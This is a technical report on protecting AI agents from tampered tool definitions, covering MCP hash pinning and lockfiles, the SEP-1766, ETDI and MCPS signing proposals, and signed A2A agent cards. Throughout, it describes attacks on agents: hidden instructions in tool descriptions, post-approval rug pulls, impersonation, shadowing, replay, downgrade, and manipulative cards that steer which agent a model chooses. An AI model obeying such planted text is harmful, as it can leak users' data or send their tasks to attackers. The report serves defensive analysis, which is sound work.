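Under the caching rules, a client needs to repeat the check only when it fetches a new list, because until then the model reads the copy that passed. However, the server may have changed since that copy was fetched. In one case from *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026), version 1.4.0 of GitHub's MCP server makes new repositories private by default, while version 1.3.0 makes them public. If an agent uses the newer definition to compose a call that doesn't specify visibility, and the operator rolls the server back before the call arrives, the repository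 will be public. The client would notice the changed definition only at its next listing, after the repository had been created.

### SEP-1766 and the lockfiles that already exist

SEP-1766 is a Specification Enhancement Proposal, the formal route for changing the Model Context Protocol (MCP). It would require servers to publish a SHA-256 digest for every tool, according to MCP Hangar's *ADR-004* (2026), a design record for a product that controls MCP traffic.

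The proposal is not part of the protocol. MCProspero's *RFC 001* (2026), a server developer's plan for handling outdated tool definitions, listed the proposal as active in March 2026, and MCP Hangar recorded it as open on 1 May. In late November 2026, the Model Context Protocol's index of accepted and final proposals did not include it.

SEP-1766's absence from the index doesn't mean the maintainers rejected it. SEP-1763, a related proposal for programs that inspect MCP traffic, was also missing, although WorkOS describes it as an open draft with its own working group. Under Model Context Protocol's *SEP Guidelines*, a proposal without a sponsor after 180 days becomes dormant until it finds one. SEP-1766's number suggests that its author filed it around November 2025, so if it never found a sponsor, it has probably gone dormant.

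A malicious operator can replace both the text and its published digest, or send new text with the old digest. The second attack would fool a client that compared only the published digest with its approved list. A client that computes the digest itself gains little security from the published one.

The main benefit of SEP-1766 would be a common format. If all software selected the same fields and canonicalised them in the same way, an auditor could publish the digest of a definition she had reviewed, and users could check that their server had sent the same text. Existing tools don't allow this. Assay renames the input schema field before hashing and Spinov's script doesn't, so they compute different digests for the same tool.

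Lockfiles work without any change to servers. mcpseal starts each server in the user's configuration, hashes its tool definitions and writes the digests to a lockfile, .mcp-lock.json. It then edits the configuration so that the client reaches those servers through mcpseal's proxy, which hashes every definition again whenever the client lists the tools and blocks any mismatch. The user can compare the old and new descriptions and approve the change. A team can keep the lockfile in its code repository, where colleagues see each new approval as an ordinary edit. The team has to restrict who can edit the file, because anyone who can edit it can approve a poisoned definition. The Cursor flaw involved a shared configuration file with the same weakness.

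MCP Hangar keeps digests in a central service, where an administrator approves each one. An organisation can record mismatches, warn about them or block them. The developers considered blocking every server that publishes no digest, but decided against it because older servers would stop working.

The clients most people use do none of this. In September 2026, Ameur and colleagues examined eight MCP products, including software libraries, chat and coding applications, and mcp-scan. They could determine the behaviour of six, and none of those asked for new approval when a tool's input schema changed to accept more inputs. VS Code, for example, keeps an approval as long as the tool's name stays the same. Vercel's AI SDK can report changed definitions if the developer turns this on.

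### What the first approval has to establish

mcpseal's set-up command records whatever each server sends at that moment. If a description is already poisoned, the lockfile protects the poisoned version and later flags the correction. This is the weakness of trust on first use, and MCP Hangar's developers rejected automatic pinning of first-seen definitions because of it. Kraishan still recommends trust on first use for server addresses and software packages, as something clients can do without waiting for the registry to improve.

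Both positions are reasonable, because a pin prevents an attacker from showing harmless text first and changing it later, even if nobody read the text before approving it. The attacker has to include the harmful text from the start, when somebody may read it. But many approval dialogs hide the description, so a client that adds pinning should also show the full text at the first approval.

### How many approvals pinning requires

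Nearly all mismatches will come from legitimate updates. Kraishan scanned the source code of 14,353 servers for known patterns of hidden instructions in tool descriptions and found none. The scan may have missed some poisoned tools, because it would not detect disguised instructions and it recovered tool definitions from only 4,238 repositories. Whether users keep reading the dialogs therefore depends largely on how many legitimate updates they have to approve.

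The monthly number of approvals is roughly the number of servers, times the number of tools on each, times the share of definitions that change in a month. For example, if a user has ten servers with ten tools each, and 6% of definitions change each month, the user gets 10 × 10 × 0.06 = 6 approval requests a month. Ten tools per server is realistic, since the 123 servers that Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) assembled for testing in *MCPEvol-Bench* had 1,272 tools in total.

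The 6% is an estimate based on server descriptions, because the registry doesn't store tool definitions. It stores a description of each server, of at most 100 characters, and Bharti found that 3.3% of servers changed theirs within 30 days. That figure counts a server once even if its description changes several times, so it understates how many changes need approval. Counting every change, Bharti measured 2.04 a day per 1,000 servers, or about 6% a month.

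Tool definitions may change much more often. Liu and colleagues followed 515 servers through 9,273 versions and found that 32.5% of the original tools had changed by the latest version and another 22.1% had disappeared. They didn't measure these changes over a fixed period, so the figures don't give a monthly rate.

The best evidence on approvals comes from Ameur and colleagues, who compared the actual tool definitions in 604 releases of 39 servers, published over 21 months. Pinning whole definitions would have required 2,004 new approvals for existing tools. Judging by their release counts, 26 of the servers were official reference servers, which accounted for 109 of these approvals, and 13 were popular third-party servers, which accounted for the other 1,895. The table applies the averages for these two groups to the same hypothetical user.

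| Assumption for the illustration | Approvals per month for ten servers |
|---|---|
| Servers change like the official ones (0.2 approvals per server per month) | 2 |
| Tool definitions change like registry descriptions (6% per month) | 6 |
| Servers change like the popular third-party ones (6.9 approvals per server per month) | 69 |

Monthly rates calculated from Ameur and colleagues' results are rough. The study included at most 20 releases of each server, and some servers may not have existed for the whole period, so the true rates could be higher. But a user who updates rarely would see several changes as one. A client can also group its questions to the user. One server in the study added the same two arguments to 37 tools, and a single screen could cover all of those changes. The load on users is also likely to be very uneven. In Bharti's registry data, the most active 5% of servers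 produced 61% of all changes, while three-quarters of servers never changed in 89 days.

An organisation can reduce approval requests far more by approving centrally. If 200 employees use the same ten third-party servers, individual approval means about 13,800 requests a month, while an administrator would see 69.

### Ways to ask less often

trackr.live suggests using the server's version number. If a description changes along with the version, the change goes to a queue for routine approval, and if it changes without a new version, the security team gets an alert. This sorts honest updates well, but a malicious operator can simply raise the version number to avoid the alert. The routine queue therefore needs someone who reads the new text.

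MCProspero has the server classify its own changes. For the mildest kind, the model updates itself without the user knowing. The stronger classes depend on whether old calls still work, which is useful for reliability but a poor guide to safety. In the study by Ameur and colleagues, 580 schema changes kept old calls valid. Of these, 412 allowed new values or fields, and at least 76 added or widened an argument that affects something important, such as where data goes or how a command runs.

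Ameur and colleagues propose asking for approval only when a new schema may accept input that the old one did not. Adding a field for a destination address would need approval, but making an existing field required would not. On their data, this rule needed 645 approvals, compared with 1,197 for pinning the input schema and 2,004 for pinning the whole definition.

That saving depends on ignoring descriptions, which the rule was not designed to protect. The rule would miss the WhatsApp attack, which changed a description. Of the 2,004 approvals, 807 were for changes to descriptions or titles alone, and adding those back to the 645 gives about 1,450. A client that has to detect poisoned descriptions can save little more than a quarter of its approvals this way.

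### Text that varies, and behaviour that changes without it

Some servers may have good reasons to send different descriptions to different users. Suppose an issue tracker lists the user's projects in a tool description to give the model their names. Each user's definition then has its own digest, which changes with every new project. An administrator can't approve one version for everybody, and the server can't publish a single digest for the tool as SEP-1766 would require. The operator could keep the description constant and return the project names as a tool result instead. That makes pinning possible, but the names then reach the model through text that the pin doesn't cover.

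Pinning also can't detect a change in a tool's behavior if the tool's definition stays the same. Ameur and colleagues tested this with a scripted agent, and the attack succeeded against every rule, including a full pin. Ordinary releases can also change a tool's behavior this way. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* identifies two versions of the protocol's reference Git server, released in November and December 2025, that handle the same call differently although the relevant part of the tool definition is identical.

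For a server on the user's own machine, pinning the software package as well as the tool definitions closes much of this gap. The user cannot hash a remote operator's code without access to it, but can still limit the damage, as trackr.live recommends, by giving the server narrow credentials, such as permission to read one repository instead of access to a whole account.

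## Signed tool definitions: the ETDI and MCPS proposals

A pin shows that a tool definition hasn't changed since the user approved it, but not who wrote it. Pinning therefore can't help a user tell whether a new tool really comes from the well-known company it names. Two proposals would have providers sign their tool definitions so that clients could check who provided them. *ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, June 2025) proposed the Enhanced Tool Definition Interface (ETDI). *MCPS* (Sharif, 2026) proposed a broader scheme called MCP Secure (MCPS), which also signs every message between client and server. Neither is part of MCP. In both schemes, harmful text passes the signature checks if the provider signed it.

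### How ETDI works

Under ETDI, a provider creates a key pair and publishes the public key. For each tool, the provider writes a record with the name, description, input and output schemas, version number and the permissions the tool needs. The provider signs the whole record and sends the signature with it. Bhatt and colleagues don't choose a canonical form for the record, so two programs written from their paper could reject each other's valid signatures.

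The client checks the signature before it shows the tool to the user or the model. If the signature is invalid or missing, the client can hide the tool, display a warning or refuse to run it. If the signature is valid, the client looks up the version that the user last approved:

| What the server sends | What the client does |
|---|---|
| A tool the client hasn't seen before | Asks the user |
| The approved version, with the same content | Accepts it silently |
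| The approved version number, with different content | Logs tampering and asks the user |
| A newer version | Asks the user |
| An older version | Logs a warning and accepts it |

Unless the user refuses, the client then records the version, the permissions and a hash of the content as approved.

An outsider can't send altered content under the approved version number, because it would fail the earlier signature check. If the client logs tampering after that check passes, someone with the provider's key has signed two different texts under the same version number.

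ETDI's rule for older versions has a serious gap. A comment in the pseudocode leaves the decision to the client's policy, but the code then goes on to record approval. Suppose a user has approved version 1.0 of a weather tool, and the provider then writes a poisoned description, labels it version 0.9 and signs it. A client that follows the pseudocode logs a warning, accepts the new text without asking the user, and records it as approved. As written, the code allows the kind of attack ETDI is meant to prevent, although the authors call it simplified and one extra line would fix it.

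### The hash of the backend's contract

The program behind a tool can change while the tool's definition stays the same, so ETDI lets a provider include a hash of the backend's API contract. This contract is usually an OpenAPI document listing the requests a service accepts and the form of its replies. If the contract changes, the hash changes too. The provider must then issue a new version, and the client asks the user to approve the tool again.

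This catches few harmful changes, because a contract doesn't describe what the server does with the data. Bhatt and colleagues' example of a rug pull is a "Daily Wallpaper" tool that later starts searching the user's documents for financial files and uploading them. Its provider could add this behavior without changing the contract, the definition or the version number, and every ETDI signature and version check would pass. The client's procedure also doesn't include fetching the contract to recompute its hash, so a dishonest provider could change the contract too and leave the old hash in place.

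*Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a survey of MCP security, says that ETDI's fixed version numbers prevent rug pulls because any functional change needs a new signature and new approval. However, these requirements apply only to changes that the provider declares.

In the wallpaper case, a sandbox that enforced the tool's stated permissions would block access to the documents. Bhatt and colleagues also propose a separate policy engine that allows or refuses each call based on its context, such as the user's department or the time. But they acknowledge that servers could bypass the engine, so someone would have to certify that servers don't.

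If the code is available, a client can check more than the contract. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends using evidence such as the code to verify what a tool can do, then tying permissions to its identity, version and schema hash. For servers on the user's own machine, publishers can also sign the whole package, which lets the host detect a swapped program. *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (2026) examines this arrangement. However, a harmful routine in the signed package may stay inactive during testing. Hosts also usually keep one server process running for a whole session, so that process receives the inputs of every call it serves.

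### Tokens in place of provider keys

One variant of ETDI uses OAuth, a standard for giving applications limited access to accounts and services. An identity provider, such as a company's login service, issues a signed token for each tool. The token names its issuer and can include the tool's ID, version and permissions. Clients accept tokens only from identity providers they trust, so they need keys for only a few providers instead of one for every tool maker. The identity provider can also revoke a tool's credentials.

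A token with only those contents doesn't cover the description. If a provider rewrites the description but keeps the same ID, version and permissions, the token remains valid, and the client has to rely on its stored hash to notice the change. In their analysis of this variant, Bhatt and colleagues say that changes to permissions and schemas require a new version, but they don't list changes to descriptions. The basic design requires a new version for any change, and implementers should keep that rule because hidden instructions are usually in the description.

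### The MCPS draft and its tool signatures

Sharif published MCPS as an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's standards. An individual draft is not an adopted standard. The IETF's status page for the first version, from March 2026, listed it as an individual submission with no publication stream and no responsible area director. The second version, dated 21 August 2026, gives its intended status as "Standards Track", which is Sharif's aim and not an IETF decision.

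MCPS ties each key to an identity through an "Agent Passport", a signed record containing a public key, a name and an origin (the scheme, host and port of a web address). A "Trust Authority" issues the passport, much as a certificate authority issues certificates for websites. A client connecting to a server must reject a passport whose origin differs from the server's address. The draft does not specify what origin a local server would have, although MCPS is meant to work with local servers too.

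To sign a tool definition, the author's software:

1. Builds a record of the name, description, input schema and author's origin.
2. Puts the record into JCS canonical form.
3. Computes its SHA-256 digest, called the tool hash.
4. Signs the canonical text with the author's private key.

The client verifies the signature with the key in the author's passport and checks the origin. It then compares the tool's hash with the one it pinned earlier, or pins the hash if the tool is new. If the hash has changed, the client alerts the user or rejects the tool, depending on its settings.

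As written, the client compares the hash that the server sent, and none of the listed steps includes recomputing it from the text. A dishonest provider could therefore attach the old hash to a new description, as with the published digests in SEP-1766, and the signature would still verify. Any careful implementation would recompute the hash, and *Tool Signing Specification v1* (2026), a draft from the Assay project, explicitly requires this.

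The abstract of the MCPS draft describes signatures over "the full tool object", but the signed record has only four fields. The table compares the coverage of MCPS, ETDI and Assay's draft.

| Covered by the tool signature | ETDI | MCPS | Assay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name, description and input schema | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Output schema | Yes | No | Yes |
| Annotations, such as a read-only label | Not listed | No | Yes |
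| Version number | Yes | No | Only if the definition contains one |
| Address of the author's server | Not listed | Optional | No |
| Date of signing | Not listed | No | No |

An MCPS server could therefore label a file-deleting tool as read-only without having to re-sign the tool or triggering the pin check.

### Replay and downgrade protection in MCPS

In a replay attack, an eavesdropper re-sends a message that was once valid, such as last month's tool list. To prevent this, each MCPS message contains a random number and a timestamp, both covered by the message signature. The recipient accepts each random number only once and, by default, rejects messages more than five minutes old, with a minute's allowance for inaccurate clocks.

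The tool signatures inside the messages have no such protection. A server can place an old signed definition in a fresh message, perhaps to bring back a version with a known flaw, and the signature will verify as long as the author's passport is valid. A client that pinned the newer version will detect the change, but a new client has nothing to compare the definition with. The signing date doesn't help because anyone can alter it without breaking the signature.

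In a downgrade attack, somebody between the client and server makes it appear to each that the other doesn't support MCPS. To prevent this, both sides hash the messages in which they agreed to use MCPS, then sign and exchange the result. If the hashes differ, they disconnect. But this check happens only after both sides have agreed to use MCPS. An attacker who removes every mention of it makes the server look like an ordinary one, and a client that accepts ordinary servers will continue without any checks. A client is safe from this only if its settings require MCPS. It could also keep a record of which servers have used MCPS, much as browsers do for websites that require encryption.

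Sharif's examples also use the March 2025 version of MCP, and the downgrade check relies on that version's opening handshake. The August draft does not update the examples for the July 2026 revision of MCP, which removed protocol-level sessions.

### An impersonator, an interceptor and a dishonest provider

Bhatt and colleagues give the example of an attacker who offers a document scanner under the name of a trusted company, TrustedSoft, and steals every document it scans. If the attacker writes the definition himself, he can't produce TrustedSoft's signature, so both ETDI and MCPS reject the tool.

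The attacker could instead copy TrustedSoft's real definition, signature included, and serve it from his own machine. ETDI's signed fields don't include the server's address, so the copy passes verification and the documents go to the attacker. MCPS can catch this because the signed record has a field for the author's origin, but authors may leave it out, and MCPS only recommends comparing it with the server's address. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026), a related proposal, requires the check when a signed statement lists the permitted hosts, and the client must then refuse a server at any other address.

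An impersonator who registers a similar domain name and gets their own key is harder to stop. Their signatures are valid, so only the user can notice that the name is slightly wrong.

In both designs, an interceptor who changes a description on its way to the client invalidates the signature. Encrypted connections already prevent such changes for most remote servers, so signatures are more useful when the definition passes through third-party storage, such as a cache or a marketplace. The interceptor might also delete the signature, and the result then depends on how the client treats unsigned tools.

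A dishonest provider can pass the checks in both designs. In the earlier example, the weather company signs a description that instructs the model to send it the user's messages. An ETDI client finds a valid signature on a new tool and prompts the user for approval, which the user will probably give if the dialog shows only the tool's name. An MCPS client finds a valid signature and a matching origin, then stores the hash. The MCPS draft's steps for a new tool don't include asking the user. If the provider adds the harmful sentence later, both designs can flag the change, but so can an ordinary pin.

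Sharif acknowledges this limit and warns developers not to treat a valid signature as evidence that a tool is safe. Bhatt and colleagues claim that ETDI thwarts tool poisoning, but they define tool poisoning mainly as impersonation, in which a malicious tool poses as a legitimate or harmless one. This is narrower than the term's usual meaning, which is hidden instructions in a tool definition. Invariant Labs' poisoned addition tool didn't need to imitate another product, and its author could have signed it.

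### Signing in the source code

ETDI and MCPS don't protect against an attacker who alters a provider's code repository if the provider then signs the result without reading it. *Pysealer*, by Dyga, describes software that adds signatures earlier, in a server's Python source code. There, a tool's description is usually the text at the top of the function that runs it, so one signature can cover the description and the code. The developer keeps the private key, and an automated check verifies the signatures whenever someone proposes a change to the repository.

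Dyga simulated two attacks on a tool for creating support tickets. One added hidden instructions to the tool's description, and the other added a second, misleading tool. Pysealer flagged both, the first for a broken signature and the second for a missing one. These are easy tests for any signature scheme, and Dyga considers Pysealer's effectiveness in production unproven. The Rust code that does the signing has no automated tests.

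Pysealer can sign code automatically whenever the developer saves a file. This is convenient, but it can also sign edits the developer hasn't read if malware or a misled coding agent on the developer's computer made them.

### Where the keys come from, and how to revoke them

A client can't check a signature until it has the right public key. Bhatt and colleagues suggest shipping keys with the client application, keeping them in a trusted registry or using certificate authorities, but don't choose among these. With each option, someone has to decide which key belongs to which provider.

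MCPS lets any organisation run a Trust Authority, which avoids dependence on a single company. An attacker can also run one, so clients have to choose which authorities to trust. The draft is inconsistent about unknown authorities. Its table of trust levels accepts a passport from any authority at level 1, but its verification rules treat a passport from an unknown authority as level 0, the same as no verification.

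MCPS starts requiring signed tool definitions at level 3. That level also requires the authority to have checked that the passport's holder controls the stated web address. Only level 4 requires clients to check whether an authority has revoked a passport, so at level 3 a thief with a stolen key can keep signing until the passport expires, unless the client's operator has turned on revocation checks.

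At level 4, the authority publishes a signed list of revoked passports or answers queries about individual ones. The client must get the address for these checks from the authority, not from the server being checked, which could send it to a false list. If the client can't reach the authority and has no recent answer, it rejects the passport.

An author who finds a mistake in one signed definition can publish a corrected version, but can withdraw the old signature only by revoking the whole passport, which also invalidates every other tool signed under it. The basic version of ETDI has no revocation procedure.

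### How the official MCP Registry checks names

The official MCP Registry, still in preview, already checks who may publish under a name. Model Context Protocol's authentication guide gives publishers three ways to prove this:

- With GitHub, a user called alice who logs in can publish under names beginning io.github.alice/. Only an organisation's owners can publish under its name. Ordinary members lost that right, so that they couldn't overwrite the organisation's entries.
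- With DNS, the internet's directory of domain names, the publisher adds a public key to the domain's records and logs in with the matching private key. The owner of example.com can then publish under com.example/.
- With HTTP, the publisher puts the public key in a file at a fixed address on the website, and the registry fetches it.

These checks prove that the publisher controlled an account or domain at the time of publication. They don't produce a signature on the tool definitions, which the server sends later and the registry doesn't store. The keys in DNS could in principle verify tool signatures too, but neither ETDI nor MCPS includes a way to use them for this.

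The registry's guide is unclear about old keys. According to one passage, leaving an old key in DNS will make login fail, but according to another, the registry tries every published key. If the second is correct, someone who stole the old key can still log in until the owner deletes it from DNS.

Users also depend on marketplaces to pass on the results of these checks. According to the Model Context Protocol's description of the registry, applications should read from marketplaces built on it rather than from the registry itself. A marketplace that shortens "com.example/weather" to "Weather" drops "com.example", the part of the name that the registry verified.

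The risk remains when an agent uses several servers at once. *When Tool Names Are Not Identities* (2026) studies "provider misbinding" in MCP agents, where a tool's name doesn't reliably identify its provider. ETDI's pseudocode is vulnerable to this because it looks up earlier approvals by the tool's ID alone. It should store the provider's key with the ID, so that two providers with the same tool ID don't share an approval.

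### Unsigned servers and gateways

Most servers today don't sign their tool definitions, and a client that rejected all unsigned tools would be of little use. ETDI lets the client decide how to treat them, MCPS permits them unless the client has set a minimum trust level, and Assay's draft accepts them unless the user's policy requires signatures. As long as clients accept unsigned tools, an attacker can avoid signature checks by not signing. An organisation can prevent this by requiring signatures from the few providers that supply them and reviewing other tools by hand, but individuals are unlikely to maintain a list of providers that sign.

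A gateway that combines several servers may rename tools to avoid clashes or shorten descriptions to save tokens, and any such edit breaks the author's signature. The gateway can verify the original and then sign its own version, but users must trust it to have kept the meaning. Even if the gateway changes nothing, MCPS clients that compare the author's origin with the server's address will find a mismatch, because they are connected to the gateway. These problems are manageable inside a company that runs its own gateway and treats it as the publisher. Users of a public gateway would have to trust it as much as they trust the tool authors.

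### Evidence of use

There is little evidence of how well either proposal works. Bhatt and colleagues link to prototype code but report no measurements of speed, attacks stopped or users' responses to approval requests. They list complexity, key management and the need for wide adoption among the obstacles. Sharif reports 75 tests for the Node.js version of MCPS and 53 for the Python version. Such tests can show that the software follows the design, but not that the design protects users. *MCPS* (2026), a preprint, analyses the threats to the protocol.

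The same is true of the larger test of *Attested Tool-Server Admission*. Its reference software passed eleven fixed cases, such as a missing signature, an expired key and one altered byte. A language model then generated tens of thousands of variations, including 14,378 forged statements. These tests are good evidence that the verifier rejects forgeries, but they don't cover a trusted signer who approves a harmful server.

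Sharif has sought wider backing for MCPS by drafting an enhancement proposal for MCP and an application to the Open Source Security Foundation's sandbox for new projects. *MCPS*, the reference implementation from Sharif's company CyberSecAI, describes the protocol as patent pending, so other companies will probably want clear licence terms before they build on it.

Competing designs may slow adoption further, and optional signing has had low uptake even for ordinary software. *When Tool Names Are Not Identities* cites at least three more signing schemes for MCP. Signatures made for one scheme generally won't verify in another, so a provider would have to choose one or sign everything several times. Small errors can also cause verification to fail within a single scheme. Assay's draft includes the length of a fixed label in the data to sign, but gives that length as 35 bytes in one place and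 38 in another. The correct length is 35, and a correct verifier would reject signatures from software that used 38.

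## Signed agent cards in the Agent2Agent protocol

MCP has no standard way to sign tool definitions, but the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) has one for a similar kind of text. A2A is an open standard that lets one AI agent find another and give it work. A trip-planning agent could use it to ask another company's agent for a weather forecast. Google released A2A in April 2025 and handed it to the Linux Foundation that June.

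### What an agent card contains

Each agent's provider publishes an agent card, a JSON file that lists the agent's name, address, abilities and authentication requirements. A client can fetch the card from a fixed location on the provider's website, find it in a catalogue or receive it through its configuration. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* calls the abilities "skills", but they are entries in the card and are unrelated to SKILL.md folders. Each skill has an identifier, a name, a description and some tags, and can include example requests.

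The client usually puts this text into its model's context, and the model decides which agent gets the task. A card can therefore mislead the model before the advertised agent has done anything. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) describes two such attacks. In shadowing, an attacker copies a trusted card and changes only the address, so that the client sends its tasks to the attacker. In context poisoning, the card's descriptions or example requests contain instructions for the client's model.

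### Signing is optional

Version 0.3 of the protocol, from July 2025, added a signatures field to the agent card. Version 1.0, from March 2026, specified how to produce and check a signature. Under version 1.0, providers "may" sign their cards, and clients "should" verify at least one signature before trusting a card. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), which cites the specification as it stood on 2 November 2026, also describes signing as optional.

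The specification's section on signing doesn't state what a client must do if a signature is missing or invalid. A client that logs the failure and uses the card anyway goes against a recommendation but doesn't violate a requirement. Clients must not use expired or revoked keys, but the section doesn't explain how to check whether a provider has revoked a key.

This leaves the decision to developers. The official Python library raises separate errors for missing and invalid signatures, so an application can easily refuse both kinds of card, but only if its developer has added the check. In AG2, a framework for building agents, signing and verification are separate options, both off by default, according to AG2's *Card Signing*.

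Some software also drops the signature. Google Cloud's *AgentCard* describes a trimmed card with five fields, none of them for signatures. A client that receives only this version can't verify the provider's signature, because the signature covers the full card.

### Signing a small card and then changing it

Suppose a provider wants to sign this card. The example omits three required fields, including the agent's address, to keep it short.

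```json
{
  "name": "Weather Agent",
  "description": "Answers questions about the weather.",
  "version": "1.0.0",
  "capabilities": {"streaming": false, "extensions": []},
  "skills": [{
    "id": "forecast",
    "name": "Forecast",
    "description": "Gives a three-day forecast for a city.",
    "tags": ["weather"]
  }]
}
```

The signature uses the JSON Web Signature (JWS) format, a general standard for signing data. The provider's software:

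1. Removes fields that only contain default values. The empty list of extensions goes, but "streaming" stays, because it is an optional field that the provider explicitly set to false. Required fields always stay.
2. Leaves out the signatures field, if there is one, since a signature can't cover itself.
3. Puts the rest into JCS canonical form, the same form that some pinning tools use.
4. Writes a short header with the signing algorithm, the type of signature and an identifier for the key.
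5. Encodes the header and the canonical card in base64url, which represents data using only letters, digits, hyphens and underscores, and joins the two with a full stop.
6. Signs the result with the private key, and adds the encoded header and the signature to the card's signatures field.

After step 3, the card is a single line:

```json
{"capabilities":{"streaming":false},"description":"Answers questions about the weather.","name":"Weather Agent","skills":[{"description":"Gives a three-day forecast for a city.","id":"forecast","name":"Forecast","tags":["weather"]}],"version":"1.0.0"}
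```

To verify the card, the client extracts the signature, finds the public key, repeats the first three steps on the card it received and checks the signature against the result.

If someone edits a catalogue's copy of the card to describe a "thirty-day" forecast, the client can still extract the signature, find the key and canonicalise the card. But the last step, checking the signature, fails because the canonical text now contains "thirty-day". The failure shows that something changed, but not which field.

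The editor could also delete the signatures field, and a client that accepts unsigned cards would then accept this one.

Software that fills in missing fields with default values when it reads a card may compute a different canonical text from the signer's and reject a valid signature. The specification also recommends that programs ignore fields they don't recognise. If a client drops such fields before it verifies the card, an attacker can add one containing instructions and the signature will still pass, which is more dangerous than rejecting a valid card. As with pinning, the client must give its model the same record it checked.

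### Finding the right key

The header can also include the web address of a file containing the provider's public keys. The client downloads the key from there or uses one it has already stored for that provider.

Downloading the signing key is risky because whoever signs the card chooses the download address. An attacker can alter the card, sign it with their own key and link to a key file on their own website. Every verification step in the specification will then succeed. To prevent this, the client has to check that the key file belongs to the expected provider, or accept only trusted keys it has already stored. The specification permits a store of trusted keys but doesn't require one.

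A card can have several signatures, so that a provider can introduce a new key before retiring the old one. Because no signature covers the signatures field, anyone can add another without invalidating those already there. A client that accepts any valid signature would therefore accept a card that an attacker had altered and signed with their own key. The provider's name in the card doesn't prove who issued it, because anyone can write "Google" there. Ghumare therefore advises developers to verify the signature first, then decide separately whether to trust the organisation behind the key.

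Unlike ETDI's signature, A2A's covers the agent's address. An attacker who copies a signed card unchanged only sends clients to the real agent, and changing the address invalidates the signature. Shadowing therefore fails if the client has the right key.

As with tool definitions, a signature is most useful when the card comes from a catalogue or a cache. If the card is downloaded directly from the provider's website, the signature could still reveal tampering by an intruder who controls the website but not the signing key. But if the key file is on the same website, the intruder can replace that too, and only clients that stored the old key will notice.

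As with MCPS tool signatures, an attacker can serve an old card whose signature is still valid, perhaps to restore an address the provider has abandoned. Clients that pin cards would notice the change, but they can't reliably tell from version numbers whether a change is a legitimate update. *A2A agent cards*, on specification.website, advises providers to raise the version number when they change an ability's identifier, the agent's address or its technical capabilities, but doesn't list changes to descriptions.

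### Signed claims can still be false

If the weather company itself signs a card that promises a thirty-day forecast, the signature is valid whether or not the agent can produce that forecast. *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) makes the same point about correctly signed cards and tests how well language models can spot manipulative text in them.

A search of 36.1 million web domains found 310 valid agent cards. Two people labelled each card from its text alone and, after discussing their few disagreements, classed 282 as benign, 27 as suspicious and one as malicious. The malicious card was for a cryptocurrency analysis agent, and its description contained an instruction to recommend that agent above others. The description had none of the commands typical of a prompt injection and read much like advertising, so some people might call it aggressive marketing.

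For a controlled test, Guirao Aguilera and colleagues took 60 of the benign cards and made ten manipulated versions of each, one per attack type. Some exaggerated the agent's performance, some misrepresented its abilities, and others tried to influence automated reviewers. Nine language models then judged the 600 manipulated cards and the 60 originals. The table shows results for five of the models. Its last row comes from a separate test on the 282 benign cards found online.

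| | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Mistral Nemo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exaggerated or promotional claims caught | 100% | 75% | 82% | 65% | 23% |
| Misleading abilities caught | 98% | 85% | 88% | 75% | 13% |
| All ten attack types caught | 97.0% | 91.0% | 92.3% | 88.0% | 33.7% |
| Benign cards from the web flagged | 5.0% | 25.9% | 28.4% | 45.7% | 14.9% |

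GPT-5.5 was clearly the best judge. It flagged one of the 60 originals (1.7%), but the 5.0% from the larger set is a better estimate of its false alarm rate. On the full set of real cards, it caught 25 of the 28 suspicious or malicious ones and wrongly flagged 14 benign ones. More than a third of its warnings were therefore false, which would be tolerable if a person reviewed them but awkward for a client that blocked cards automatically.

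In another test, the models judged 260 manipulative cards that Claude Sonnet 4.6 had written from scratch. GPT-5.5 caught 92.3% of them and Mistral Nemo 25.8%. Exaggeration was harder to spot here, and Claude Opus 4.8 caught only 57% of the exaggerated cards.

GPT-5.5's 98% score for misleading abilities mostly shows that the deceptive cards in the test looked deceptive, because the models evaluated only the text and never tested the agents. A plausible lie looks the same as an honest claim. Checking an ability requires giving the agent tasks with known answers. Even then, the provider can later change the program behind the address without changing the card.

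The tests also don't show how often a client would choose a manipulated card. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues cite an experiment by Deshmukh and colleagues in which altered cards redirected clients to an attacker's address. *Under the Hood of SKILL.md* (2026) offers an agent two skills that work identically, but adds a sentence of praise or persuasion to one description to see which skill the agent prefers. The same method could measure the effect of exaggeration alone in agent cards. Small edits to tool descriptions can greatly change how often models choose a tool, so exaggerating an agent card probably makes clients choose it more often too.

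As an alternative to relying on the publisher's own text, *Cartograph* (2026) proposes cards for MCP servers in which an operator generates and signs the descriptions. The operator may use the publisher's description as a hint but never copies it word for word. The signature then identifies someone other than the publisher who vouches for the description, although a misleading hint could still influence the operator's text.

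### MCP Server Cards

MCP now has its own discovery file, the Server Card. Model Context Protocol's November 2026 index lists the proposal for it, SEP-2127, as a protocol extension with final status. *MCP Server Cards (Experimental Extension)*, which documents an earlier draft, describes a JSON file that identifies a remote server and contains the information clients need to connect.

It is unclear whether the final Server Card format provides for signatures or digests. Without them, a client that downloads a card over an encrypted connection can confirm which website sent it, but a copy from a catalogue has no such protection. *Add experimental Server Cards support (SEP-2127)* (dsp-ant, 2026) proposed library code that lets clients "fetch and validate" a card before they connect. This validation probably checks the card's structure, which would not reveal a false description. A separate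 IETF-hosted draft on MCP discovery has a section on signing a server's discovery file.

A signature on a Server Card wouldn't cover the server's tool definitions unless the card also contained their digests, because the client gets the definitions later, from the server's tools/list reply.

According to Lumar's *MCP server card*, the Server Card format became final only on 6 October 2026, and adoption is still at the pilot stage. The final version reserves an address directly under the server's own address and doesn't recommend the location used in the earlier draft, so clients may not find some early cards.

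### How many providers sign their cards

There is no reliable count of signed agent cards. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues did not report how many of their 310 cards had signatures. Some cards may have a signature outside the standard field. In May, AgentLair (2026) proposed putting the signature in an extra field, which clients that follow the specification would probably ignore.

Agent cards are rare. Lane (2026), in *Most Published Agent Cards Are Not Actually A2A*, checked 22,341 web hosts belonging to API providers and found cards from 65 providers. Fifteen of these used an address that the protocol stopped using in 2025. Lane also reported that only ten of the cards followed version 1.0, but his checks seem to have used field names from an earlier version, so the true number may be higher.

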